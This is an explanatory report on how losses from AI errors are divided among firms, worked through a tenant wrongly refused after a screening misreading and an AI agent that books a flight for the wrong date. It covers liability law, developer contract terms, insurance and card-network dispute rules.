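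The Federal Reserve estimated that fraud with cards used in person fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while fraud with cards used remotely, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, but a chip doesn't protect a card number typed into a website, so some thieves probably moved online. The UK may have seen something similar with transfers abroad. Errors in tenant screening don't move in this way because nobody causes them on purpose, so a liability shift is more promising for Ana's problem than for fraud.

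For screening, the required safeguard could again be a match on two identifiers. An integrator that skipped it would bear the loss. If the integrator used it, the loss would fall on a manager that refused the applicant without looking at the court record. The rule must also assign the loss when everyone used the safeguards. The issuer bears it in the table above, and the integrator could bear it here.

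### Joint and several liability under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR protects the injured person best, because she can claim her whole loss from any responsible firm that took part in the same processing of her data.

If Ana claimed the equivalent of $2,400 from the property manager, the manager could recover $1,200 from the integrator and $480 from the developer, and would bear $720. If the integrator is bankrupt, the other two firms split its $1,200 in proportion to their fault, 20 to 30, as shown in the table at the start of this section. The developer therefore bears an extra $480 and the manager an extra $720.

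Article 82 does not specify who bears a missing share. It lets the firm that paid recover from each other firm the part that corresponds to that firm's responsibility. On a strict reading, the manager could recover only $480 from the developer and would bear the remaining $1,920, despite having only 30% of the fault. National law may divide the missing share more evenly. A rule-maker copying Article 82 should specify which result it wants, because the choice changes the manager's loss by $480.

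Ana may not be able to claim against all three firms either. Under the GDPR, a company that only processes data on another's instructions is liable only if it broke the duties the regulation places on such companies or went beyond its instructions. A developer that only supplied a model for the integrator to run might not process her data. If only the other two firms were liable, they would split the loss 50 to 30, or $1,500 and $900.

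The manager might also argue that it had no part in matching the files. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the EU Court of Justice held that the operator of a website with an embedded Facebook "Like" button was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it later. By the same reasoning, the manager could be responsible for ordering the report and relying on it, but not for the integrator's database. Ana would answer that the manager itself used false data about her when it made the refusal.

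### Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the state's 2024 AI law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions made from that date. It covers software that has a real influence on decisions about jobs, home rentals and purchases, loans, insurance, education, health care and essential public services, but not trivial uses such as scheduling.

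The bill divides firms into developers and deployers. The integrator in Ana's case is a "developer" under the bill because it sells the screening product. The company that trained the underlying model is also a developer if it designed, marketed or contracted its model for such a product, but not if the integrator built the model in without that company's knowledge. Many suppliers of general-purpose models might therefore fall outside the bill.

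The property manager must tell applicants that it uses such software, which it can do with a prominent public notice. After a refusal, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain how Ana can ask for the product's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of the data used. This is close to the notice she needs, but she would probably have signed the other lease before it arrived.

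Ana can ask how to correct false data and ask for a person to reconsider the refusal. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overturn the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence available, which in Ana's case would include the court record. The reviewer can't simply defer to the software. However, the manager has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the bill itself sets no deadline for it and doesn't require the manager to keep the flat open. The state attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt more detailed rules on both notices and reviews.

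Developers and deployers must keep records showing that they complied, including version numbers, for at least three years. The bill doesn't expressly require them to log each applicant's result. Developers must also tell deployers about the product's limits and about updates likely to affect its results.

In lawsuits alleging discrimination under state law, the Colorado bill requires the court to divide fault between deployers and developers according to how much each contributed. The bill doesn't create joint and several liability, except where existing law allows it. Since 1986, the state's general rule for injury claims has been that each defendant pays only its own share.

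If Ana had a discrimination claim and the court used the 20%, 50% and 30% shares, she would collect $480 from the developer, $1,200 from the integrator and $720 from the deployer. If the integrator were bankrupt, she would collect $1,200 in total. If the law also didn't reach the developer and the court still gave it 20% of the fault, she could lose another $480.

Some states make exceptions to proportionate liability. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole loss if its share of the fault is more than 50%. That wouldn't help Ana, because the integrator's share is exactly 50%, and the integrator is bankrupt anyway.

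A developer isn't liable under this part of the bill for a use that it did not intend, advertise, document or contract for. Suppose an integrator sells software for checking payslips, and a property manager uses it to rank applicants by neighbourhood. The manager alone would be liable for the discrimination. The rule is reasonable if the developer's documents clearly describe the product's purpose, but it gives developers a reason to describe that purpose narrowly.

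Colorado voids contract terms that make one firm cover another's liability for the other's own part in a discriminatory decision. Without this rule, an integrator with more bargaining power could make the manager promise to repay the integrator's $1,200 share, and the manager would bear $1,920 of the $2,400. The rule also preserves the integrator's reason to be careful. Under the UK scam scheme, payment firms that serve businesses often pass the cost of refunds on to their corporate customers and so, as Erceg and colleagues point out, lose their financial reason to prevent fraud. Colorado still allows insurance, and it lets a developer rely on an indemnity if a deployer used the product in an unintended way and the developer had supplied the required information.

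Only the attorney general can enforce the duties on notice, human review and records. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the firm broke the rules knowingly or repeatedly. The bill gives the state's legal department $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it needs two-fifths of an extra full-time employee.

Ana can't sue for a late notice or a missing review, because the bill creates no new right for individuals to sue. She could still sue the integrator under existing federal law for a careless report, but the bill's rules for dividing fault, and probably its ban on indemnities, wouldn't apply because that claim isn't about discrimination. The bill would help Mary Louis or Derek Mobley more, because their claims were about discrimination.

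### Why a half share can be too small

Economists judge these rules mainly by how many losses they prevent. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting a loss on whoever could avoid it most cheaply, the party later writers call the "cheapest cost avoider". *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (1987), by Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin, applies similar ideas to payments and judges rules by how well they spread losses so that nobody suffers a ruinous one, reduce the number of losses, and keep down the cost of deciding who pays.

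The third aim matters for small claims. If the integrator persuaded a judge that it was 40% at fault instead of 50%, it would save $240 on Ana's case, much less than a lawyer would charge to argue the point. Proportionate liability makes more sense when one ruling on fault can settle many claims about the same product.

A firm's share of the loss affects how much it spends on prevention. Suppose an integrator's product causes 1,000 wrong refusals a year and each costs the applicant $2,400, for a total of $2.4 million. A better identity check would cost $1 million a year and halve the errors, saving applicants $1.2 million, so it is worth buying.

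- An integrator that bears the whole loss saves $1.2 million by spending $1 million, so it buys the check.
- An integrator that bears half saves $600,000, so it doesn't.

The integrator would have to bear more than 83% of the loss ($1 million ÷ $1.2 million) for the check to be worthwhile. The UK's half share may still have worked well because many receiving banks had previously paid nothing, and some improvements probably cost little compared with the losses they prevented.

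The firms could avoid this problem by sharing the cost of the check. If the integrator paid $500,000 and the property managers together paid the same, each side would save $600,000. But hundreds of managers would have to agree, and each would be better off if the others paid.

A proportionate share gives better incentives than a fixed half if buying the check clears the integrator of fault. An integrator that is 50% at fault without the check would owe $1.2 million a year, but it would owe nothing if it bought the check. This advantage depends on courts recognising which checks are good enough. A liability shift is more predictable, but it can make firms spend too much. If skipping the check made the integrator responsible for the full $2.4 million, it would be willing to pay $2 million for a check that prevents only $1.2 million of harm. A rule-maker should therefore compare a safeguard's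 cost with its benefit before requiring it.

### When both firms can prevent errors

Putting the whole loss on one firm leaves the other with no reason to be careful. Suppose the managers could also look up court records, at a total cost of $200,000 a year. This would prevent 200 wrong refusals that the integrator's check would miss, such as those based on cases a court had since dismissed, and save applicants $480,000.

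| Who bears the loss | Who buys a check | Cost of checks | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Nobody | $0 | $2.40m | $2.40m |
| Integrator and managers, half each | Managers | $0.20m | $1.92m | $2.12m |
| The integrator | Integrator | $1.00m | $1.20m | $2.20m |
| The integrator, except for errors that a manager's skipped check would have caught | Both | $1.20m | $0.72m | $1.92m |

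On these figures, an equal split is better than making the integrator bear the whole loss, even though it doesn't lead the integrator to buy its check. The best result comes from making the integrator fully liable but shifting liability to managers that don't check the court record. This also suits small landlords, who can avoid the loss with a cheap check that they control. Similarly, the developer could be required to repay the integrator when the logs show that the model misread the papers.

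These calculations assume that every wrongly refused applicant is paid. If only 12% claimed, the rate at which Medicare Advantage patients appeal denials, the integrator would owe $288,000 a year even if it bore all of each loss. The $1 million check would then save it only $144,000, so liability alone would not make the integrator buy it, however the firms divided the loss. This is another reason to require the check directly, or to make the integrator find and pay people who never complained.

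## Making sure the responsible firm pays

Dividing Ana's $2,400 among the firms settles what each one owes. Whether each firm pays its share also depends on its contracts with the others and on how much money it has.

### What model developers promise

An integrator usually buys access to a model on the developer's standard terms. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer gets the service "as is", with no promise of accurate answers. The customer has to judge whether an answer suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. Under its Services Agreement of May 2025, OpenAI promises that the service will broadly match its documentation, but not that its content will be accurate. The January 2026 version has the same cap on liability as the May 2025 version, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such terms.

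Customers who use Google's Gemini models through its programming interface accept Google's general terms for all such interfaces (Google, 2021) and the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (Google, 2026). The additional terms make customers responsible for how they use what the model generates.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | No promise | No promise | No promise |
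| Losses it won't pay for | Indirect losses, lost profits | Indirect losses, lost profits | Financial losses, indirect losses |
| Most it will pay | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, with no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 6 months' fees, or it can supply the service again |
| Claims the customer must cover | Claims about the data it sent or its breaches of the usage rules | Claims related to its own application | Claims about misuse, breaches of the terms or the data it sent |

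The developers do accept one risk, which is copyright claims over the model's output. If someone sues an integrator on these grounds, Anthropic and OpenAI will generally defend the claim and pay any award. Google Cloud makes a similar promise for a range of its products. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the safeguards that some customers must install to get the same protection.

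This protection has wide exclusions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) withdraw it if the customer ignored OpenAI's filters, altered the output, or combined the output with another company's products. An integrator always combines the model with its own product, so it should try to narrow that last exclusion before relying on the protection.

These promises wouldn't help with Ana's claim, which is about a false eviction, but they show that developers can take on a risk their customers care about. The developer is the natural firm to cover copyright claims because only it knows what went into its training data. It also controls how well its model reads court papers, but it can't easily predict how many wrong decisions a misreading will cause.

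### Ana's claim under the contract

Suppose the property manager has paid Ana $2,400 and collected half of it from the integrator. The integrator's log shows that the court paper gave the evicted tenant's date of birth and that the model left it out. The integrator asks the developer for its $1,200, and runs into these problems:

1. The developer hasn't broken a promise, because it never promised accuracy. OpenAI's promise about documentation would help only if the documentation described this kind of reading as reliable.
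2. The developer can call the $1,200 an indirect loss, since the integrator lost it by compensating someone else. Google's exclusion of "financial losses" is even harder to get around.
3. Claiming costs too much. Anthropic's American customers must spend 45 days trying to settle and then go to arbitration in San Francisco, where the filing fee alone could exceed $1,200.

The integrator could sue for negligence instead of breach of contract, but Anthropic's liability limits expressly cover negligence too. The cap makes no difference in a single case, because the $1,200 at stake is probably less than a year's fees.

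### A thousand refusals under one cap

Suppose the integrator sells 500,000 reports a year at $30 each and pays the developer 10 cents per report, or $50,000 a year. Suppose also that the model's misreadings cause 1,000 wrong refusals like Ana's. The integrator's half of the loss would be $1.2 million.

Even if the firm won every argument above, it could recover at most $50,000 from a developer with a 12-month cap. That is $50 per refusal, or about 4% of what the firm paid out, and compensation for 41 cases would nearly reach the cap. With Google's six-month cap, the firm could recover at most $25,000.

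The cap also weakens the developer's reason to fix the model. Suppose a fix would cost $200,000 and save applicants $2.4 million. This customer could still claim no more than $50,000 from the developer. The incentive is stronger when many customers have the same problem, because each has its own cap. With 100 such integrators, the developer could owe $5 million if they could all show that it had broken a duty.

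### Indemnities that reverse the shares

An indemnity, a promise to cover another firm's losses, can completely undo a loss-sharing rule. Even after the judge splits Ana's loss 20%, 50% and 30%, the integrator could have to cover the developer's share, because OpenAI's standard agreement requires it to cover claims related to its own application. The integrator might then put a similar clause in its contract with the manager.

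| Who bears Ana's $2,400 | Developer | Integrator | Property manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's shares | $480 | $1,200 | $720 |
| The integrator must repay the developer | $0 | $1,680 | $720 |
| The manager must also repay the integrator | $0 | $0 | $2,400 |

Ana signed neither contract, so she keeps whatever claims she had. But the firm that made the most serious mistake now pays nothing, and a landlord with two flats could have to pay everyone's share.

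The caps don't apply to these promises. In the example of 1,000 refusals, the developer's 20% share would be $480,000. The integrator could owe the developer that full amount, while the developer would never owe the integrator more than $50,000. Anthropic's clause is narrower than OpenAI's. It covers claims about the data a customer sends, which could include Ana's court papers, except to the extent that the claim is about Anthropic's own violation of the law.

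The customer must also cover claims that result from breaking the usage rules, so those rules affect who pays. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets extra requirements, including human oversight, for uses with a high risk of harm to individuals. Anthropic has said that these requirements apply only when consumers see the output. A screening report goes to a property manager, so the integrator could probably sell unreviewed reports without breaking this rule.

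Integrators can also pass the developer's warnings about accuracy on to their own customers. Law Insider, a database of contracts, lists three agreements in which a software company repeats Anthropic's warning about unreliable facts to its customers. Three contracts are too few to show how common the practice is, but a property manager should check for such a clause before assuming that the integrator accepts responsibility for its reports.

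Larger buyers get better terms. In the version of its agreement that the US government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026, OpenAI removed the customer's duty to indemnify it and lifted the cap on its own liability for fraud and for deaths or injuries caused by its negligence. Bargaining power doesn't fully explain this, because federal purchasing rules already make open-ended indemnities unenforceable against government agencies. OpenAI agreed to keep selling to the government under that restriction.

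### How card payments secure the money

A shop can sign a fair contract and still have no money when its customers want refunds. Card networks deal with this by requiring the shop's acquirer to pay if the shop loses a chargeback and can't.

Suppose a furniture shop that sells $50,000 a month takes payment for 300 desks at $200 each, then closes without delivering any of them. The customers' banks claim back $60,000 from the shop's acquirer. The acquirer had been holding back 10% of the shop's sales for six months at a time, a common arrangement called a rolling reserve, so it has $30,000 of the shop's money and loses the other $30,000.

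An acquirer therefore has good reason to check a shop's finances before taking it on and to watch its complaints afterwards. It can demand a larger reserve or close the account. Mastercard keeps a list of merchants that acquirers have dropped for reasons such as fraud or too many chargebacks, and other acquirers consult it before accepting a new merchant. A dropped merchant stays on the list for five years, so it may struggle to take cards anywhere.

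Reserves are hard on honest businesses too, because they tie up cash. In April 2008, Frontier Airlines filed for bankruptcy protection after First Data, its card processor, moved to hold back more of its ticket money. First Data was protecting itself against refunds for flights that Frontier might not operate, but Frontier needed the cash to keep flying.

The integrator in Ana's case takes $15 million a year from landlords. If 12% of the 1,000 wrongly refused applicants claimed, matching the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage, their claims would total $288,000. A reserve of 2% of sales, held for a year, would hold $300,000, enough to cover these claims. If everyone claimed, the reserve would have to be 16% of sales, which many small software companies couldn't afford.

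### Who could play the acquirer's part

An acquirer, the bank that processes a shop's card payments, can make the shop pay because it handles the shop's money and can stop serving it. Few firms in an AI supply chain have both powers over another firm in the chain.

| Firm | What it could use | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| App store | It collects payments before paying the seller, and can remove the product | Screening companies usually sell to landlords directly |
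| Cloud host | It can switch off the servers, and some hosts collect payments through a marketplace | It can't see the decisions, and the integrator can move to another host |
| Model developer | It can suspend access to the model | It never handles the landlords' money, and may have caused the error |
| Property-management software | It can collect the screening fee and choose which products to offer | It may sell a competing screening product |

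The model developer is the most obvious candidate, because its terms already let it cut integrators off. Anthropic can suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking its rules, and it can require payment in advance. But the integrator's prepaid fees are small compared with the harm it could do. Even a full year's fees of $50,000 would pay for only 20 claims like Ana's, so the developer would have to ask for a separate deposit.

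The developer would also be judging claims in which it might be at fault. A card acquirer has no such conflict, because it doesn't make the desks. An integrator could also avoid the arrangement by running a freely downloadable model on its own servers, since nobody could cut off its access.

Where landlords order screening reports through property-management software, the software company is a better guarantor. It could hold back 2% of each screening fee as a reserve and pay applicants when the integrator couldn't. It would only need to know how often things go wrong, not how the integrator matches records, just as an acquirer doesn't need to know how a shop packs its desks. The company would have better grounds to object to the cost. If it had to cover every loss beyond the reserve, it might offer only the largest screening companies, making it harder for new ones to enter the market.

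Where no such firm exists, a legislature can require the integrator to provide security itself. California requires credit-repair companies to post a $100,000 bond, which would cover 41 claims of $2,400. The EU's second Payment Services Directive applies the same idea to companies that start transfers from customers' bank accounts. They never hold customers' money, so to get a licence they must have professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee covering what they may owe.

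### What ordinary insurance covers

Most businesses already have general liability insurance, but the usual policy wouldn't pay for Ana's loss. It covers injuries, damaged property and a short list of other wrongs, including libel, whereas Ana lost money on rent. She might argue that a false eviction record is a kind of libel, but the standard American policy excludes claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law she'd most likely use against the integrator.

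The integrator would need professional liability insurance, often called errors and omissions cover, which pays when a firm's mistakes cost other people money. Even this insurance might be of little use against 1,000 small claims. Suppose the policy pays up to $1 million and the integrator pays the first $25,000 of each claim. If the insurer treats the refusals as separate claims of $1,200, it pays nothing. If it treats them as one claim because they share a cause, the integrator pays $25,000, the insurer pays $1 million, and $175,000 remains unpaid.

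Timing can defeat a claim too. These policies normally cover only claims made while the policy is running. If the integrator closed in June and Ana claimed in September, the insurer would pay nothing unless the integrator had bought an extension. A rule-maker that required insurance would therefore need to require the extension as well. If a firm becomes insolvent while its cover still applies, a 2010 UK law lets the injured person claim directly from the insurer.

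### Insurers' exclusions and new AI cover

Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The exclusions apply to systems that learn from data and can create content or responses. A language model that summarised Ana's court papers would probably be excluded, but a simple rule for comparing names wouldn't.

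The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an exclusion that removes cover for claims arising from anyone's actual or alleged use of AI. It applies to several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions. An integrator that accepted it would have no insurance for its main product. The integrator might not be covered even if a clerk had merged the two files, because Ana's lawyers would probably mention the AI in their complaint. AIG and Great American also sought regulators' approval for AI exclusions in 2025, though AIG said it had no plans to use them.

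Insurers have a sensible reason to be cautious, because a faulty model update could cause errors on the same day at every integrator that uses the model, and one insurer might have sold policies to most of them. Insurers can cover house fires cheaply because one fire rarely causes another across the country. The new exclusions are optional, however, so an integrator that needs cover may still find it at a higher price.

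Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has covered the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla tests the model first, and the policy is meant to pay if the model later performs worse than expected from the test.

That suits a chatbot that deteriorates after an update, but it suits Ana's integrator less well. A product that wrongly refuses one applicant in 500 both during testing and afterwards hasn't got worse, but it still harms 1,000 people a year. To cover Ana's loss, a policy would have to pay for the wrong decisions themselves, including the number the insurer expected. The insurer would charge for those in the premium, which would at least put a price on the integrator's errors.

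### Private contracts or mandatory limits

The best argument for leaving these questions to contract is that a developer can't tell how much harm each customer might cause, because it sells the same model to poets and tenant-screening companies. The integrator knows how many reports it sells and who relies on them. To cover the integrator's $1.2 million, the developer would need to add $2.40 to its price of 10 cents per report. The integrator could cover it by raising the price of a $30 report by 8%.

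This argument supports making the integrator responsible first. It doesn't justify every term in the developers' contracts, because the integrator can price only the risks it knows about. The developer has the test results and can change the model from one month to the next. A small integrator also can't negotiate. Anthropic can post new terms that take effect 30 days later, and the customer may have to accept them or leave.

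People harmed by an AI decision never agreed to the contracts between the firms. Those contracts don't take away their claims, but can leave them with a claim against a bankrupt integrator while the developer keeps its money. A price that the developer and integrator both accept can still be wrong if it leaves out the harm to people outside the deal.

Some laws already limit how firms can use contracts to shift liability. In 2025, California's Supreme Court ruled that a firm can't use a contract to limit the damages it owes for a wilful injury, but that won't help with an ordinary misreading. In the UK, a firm can rely on a standard term that limits its liability for carelessness only if the term is reasonable, which depends partly on whether the firm could have insured itself. But many international contracts fall outside that law, and Anthropic's UK customers contract under Irish law. Colorado's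 ban on some indemnities applies only to discrimination claims.

A narrower mandatory rule would let the firms set most of the price themselves. They could cap liability for ordinary business losses, such as the integrator's lost sales, but the rule would void any term that made one firm repay another for the other's own error. The developer's cap would also stop applying to compensation for people wrongly refused after the integrator had reported a fault in the model. If the integrator reported the misreading after the first 100 refusals and the developer did nothing, the developer would owe the integrator its $1,200 for each of the next 900, or $1.08 million, so it would be well worth paying $200,000 for a fix.

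The integrator would still bear the cost of the first 100 refusals. To make sure it could pay, the law could require it to hold a bond, a reserve or insurance that covers wrong decisions and continues for at least a year after the firm closes. The required amount should depend on the number of reports it sells, so that a new company selling 5,000 reports a year doesn't need the same security as one selling 500,000.

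## Disputes over purchases made by AI agents

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, have begun to buy things with their users' cards. These purchases involve AI firms as well as banks, but the card networks' dispute rules apply only to the banks and the merchant.

On Monday 7 June, Ana tells an AI agent, "Book me a flight to Chicago next Friday, under $500." Earlier in the conversation she mentioned a wedding there on Saturday 19 June, so she means Friday 18 June. The agent buys a non-refundable $420 ticket for 11 June. Nobody stole her card, the price is under her limit, and the airline sold the ticket the agent ordered.

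US rules generally give airline customers 24 hours to cancel without a penalty, but only if they book at least a week before departure. This flight leaves in four days, so Ana could lose the $420 even if she notices the mistake immediately.

### The firms behind the ticket

| Firm | Its part in the purchase | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model that read "next Friday" | The text that the platform sends to the model |
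| Agent platform | Runs the agent and connects it to Ana's card | The whole conversation |
| Airline | Sells the ticket | The passenger, route and date |
| Acquirer | Receives the payment for the airline | The amount and the airline |
| Card network | Links the two banks | The payment and, in some programmes, a record of Ana's instruction |
| Issuer | Approves the payment and bills Ana | The payment and, in some programmes, the same record |

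One company can be both developer and platform. Like the integrator in Ana's tenancy case, the platform builds the model into a product, but here Ana is its customer and has a contract with it.

That contract doesn't bring the platform that chose the wrong Friday into Ana's card dispute. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), OpenAI's guidance for shops that sell through its agents makes the seller the "merchant of record", the business that handles refunds and chargebacks.

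### Why no dispute category fits

Neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public dispute guides have a code for a mistake by an agent, as TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* points out. Ana's issuer would have to choose one of the ordinary codes. Visa's closest ones are:

| Visa code | What Ana would have to say | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4, fraud in an online or phone purchase | She didn't authorise the payment | She asked the agent to buy a ticket |
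| 12.5, incorrect amount | The airline charged the wrong price | The price was $420 |
| 13.1, not received | The airline didn't provide the flight | The plane leaves on time on 11 June |
| 13.3, not as described | The ticket differs from the airline's description | The airline listed it as a flight on 11 June |
| 13.7, cancelled services | She cancelled and the airline wrongly kept her money | The airline sold the ticket as non-refundable |

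Ana might have an argument under the last code if the airline showed its refund terms only to the agent. Most consumer law still assumes the merchant deals directly with the consumer at the point of sale, according to the law firm Stinson's *Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti Examine Compliance Challenges in New Agentic Payments Framework* (2026). The airline would reply that it can't control what her agent shows her. The networks' separate compliance procedure, for losses that no code covers, wouldn't help either, because the airline's bank broke no rule.

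If the issuer accepts one of these imperfect claims, the code it chooses can determine who loses the $420. On a fraud claim, the issuer typically bears the loss if the payment went through a network's agent programme, which verifies the agent and replaces the card number with a substitute token. If the agent typed Ana's card number into an ordinary checkout page, the airline normally bears it. 3-D Secure would normally protect the airline, but agents often can't complete that check. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that the issuer's software detects a data-centre address and no typing, flags a possible bot, and requests a one-time passcode that the agent can't receive. On a "not as described" claim, the airline loses unless it shows that the ticket matched the order and its own listing.

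So the loss can fall on Ana, her bank or the airline, even though none of them misread the request. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, by the payment processor Worldpay, describes the division of liability between merchant, issuer and platform as largely unresolved in disputes that go beyond plain fraud.

Ana would have even less protection if the agent hadn't paid by card. Some agents can pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. FBT Gibbons notes that Coinbase's x402, a system built for such payments, settles instantly and gives nobody a right to reverse a payment.

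### Visa's rules on agents

Visa has written agents into its rulebook. Chargeflow describes section 4.1.23 of the edition dated 24 October 2026. It applies to registered "Agentic Payment Providers", such as Ana's platform:

- The provider must obtain the cardholder's consent and check her identity before it stores her card or acts on her instructions, and the instructions must have an expiry date.
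- The agent may buy only within the criteria she has set.
- An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days.
- Repeat orders need her consent and continue until she changes or cancels them, or they expire.
- The cardholder is responsible for the provider's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", in the words that TinyFish quotes.

Visa can also disqualify a provider from the programme. The section sets no dispute procedure, and Chargeflow says Visa doesn't explain how an issuer should apply the rule on responsibility.

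The rule is hard to reconcile with the duty to stay within the cardholder's criteria. If the agent had paid $620, the platform would have broken that duty, but Ana would still be responsible for the payment. In the actual case, the platform could say that it followed its instructions, since it had recorded the date as 11 June.

Visa's rules bind banks, however, and Ana has no contract with Visa. Her issuer could copy the rule into her card agreement, but the agreement can't take away her rights under federal law. The rule probably matters most in disputes between the two banks. If Ana denies authorising the payment, the airline's acquirer can show that a registered provider placed the order and argue that she is responsible for it.

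### Mastercard's Agent Pay

Mastercard handles purchases by agents through a product programme, Agent Pay. Its public processing rules did not mention agents when FBT Gibbons examined them in spring 2026. The programme issues "agentic tokens", substitute card credentials tied to a registered agent. It also gives the shop purchase data that, according to Mastercard, the shop can use as evidence in a dispute. Mastercard hasn't published a rule on how that evidence affects the outcome, so a bank handling Ana's claim would have to apply the ordinary dispute codes.

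### American Express' promise to cover agent errors

American Express is the only one of the three that has promised to cover the cost of this kind of mistake. The company's *The next generation of commerce* (2026) says that "in the future" American Express will protect eligible customers from charges related to an agent's error. The customer must have authorised a registered agent to make the purchase, and the agent must have sent American Express the customer's authenticated instructions. When the company announced the plan in April 2026, it was still developing the specifications for registering agents and had not published a list of registered agents.

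The promise seems to reach beyond payments that nobody authorised. Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* gives the example of a user who asks for a "quiet hotel room under $250" and gets one beside a busy street. Ana's agent made a similar mistake when it chose the wrong Friday. But because the agent had misread her, the instructions it sent to American Express would give the date as 11 June. If the company looked only at those instructions, it would conclude that the agent had bought what she asked for.

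American Express can make this promise more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it generally issues the cards on its own network, so it doesn't need thousands of banks to agree. Chargeflow notes that the announcement doesn't mention how merchants would be treated, so American Express could still try to recover the $420 from the airline.

### Approval before every purchase

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with Amex, Mastercard and Visa, avoids part of the problem by asking for the user's approval first. It launched on 13 November 2026 for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The agent never receives the real card number.

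With this design, Ana might notice "11 June" before paying. If she approved without reading it, her position would be worse than before, because a record would show she had agreed to the date. According to Chargeflow's summary of its terms, OpenAI doesn't decide or pay for refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it. Users keep their ordinary card protections, but these don't fit this case, as the table above shows.

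The approval step may also become less common. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

### What a signed instruction records

Several companies want to settle these disputes with signed purchase instructions. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone changes the signed text. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes Mastercard's version, Verifiable Intent, which joins the customer's identity, instructions and the result in one tamper-resistant record. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses one signed document for the purchase details and another for the amount.

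Ana's purchase might work like this:

1. She types her request.
2. The agent turns it into a short form: Chicago, 11 June, no more than $500, valid for one day.
3. She approves the form with her fingerprint, and her phone signs it.
4. The agent finds the $420 ticket, and the airline checks the signature.
5. The platform stores the form, the order and the payment together.

The agent makes its mistake in the second step, before anyone signs. The later steps are all correct, and the record shows a valid purchase.

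| Question | Does the signed record answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did a registered agent place the order? | Yes |
| Did Ana's phone approve the form? | Yes |
| Has anyone changed the form since? | Yes |
| Was the price within her limit? | Yes |
| Does the ticket match the date on the form? | Yes, if the form has a date |
| Does the date on the form match what Ana meant? | No |

The systems also record different things. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps shops tell approved agents from unwanted bots, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. It can prove which agent came to the airline's website. The token in OpenAI and Stripe's system works only for one merchant and one total. Neither the agent's identity nor the token's limits show the day of travel.

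Signed instructions still help with other failures. They can show that a thief's agent had no permission, that the agent spent too much, or that hidden text on a web page changed the order after Ana approved it. They also protect the airline from a customer who approved a clearly displayed date of 11 June and later regretted it.

The best evidence of a misunderstanding is the conversation. Many people would read "next Friday", typed on a Monday, as 11 June, so that phrase alone might not prove Ana's case. Her mention of a wedding on 19 June would show that the agent had enough information to choose the right date, or at least to ask. Apart from anything Ana has kept, only the platform has that text, and the dispute is about the platform's own mistake. A fair rule would require the platform to keep the relevant messages for as long as a dispute is possible, and would accept Ana's account if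 it had deleted them. An explanation written by the agent afterwards would be much weaker evidence, because the agent could produce a plausible reason for either date.

### Authorisation in US law

If Ana used a debit card, she would probably lose a claim that the payment was unauthorised. Regulation E's definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers by someone to whom the customer gave the means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) reads this exclusion as covering an AI agent that goes beyond what the customer intended. The bank has to prove authorisation if the dispute reaches court, but a signed instruction would make that easy.

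FBT Gibbons calls this a gap in the regulation, because the only legal test is whether a payment was authorised. Ana allowed the agent to pay, but she disputes how it used that permission.

Under Regulation Z, a credit card purchase is authorized if the person who used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct makes it reasonable for others to believe that someone may act for her. Ana connected her card to the agent, so the flight purchase probably counts as authorized too. She could also claim a billing error for an undelivered purchase, but the airline is ready to provide the flight it sold.

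Regulators haven't yet said how these definitions apply to AI agents. Both refer to a "person" who makes the payment, and software isn't a person. A court could treat the agent as a tool Ana used, like a web browser, or attribute its actions to the platform she authorised. Under either approach, the payment would probably count as authorised.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, could also matter. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) lists it among the rules that bear on agents. The Act recognises contracts made by automated systems, and it sometimes lets a person undo her own mistake if another party's system gave her no chance to correct it. Ana might say that "next Friday" was such a mistake, but it isn't clear that she could use the rule against the airline, which didn't run the agent.

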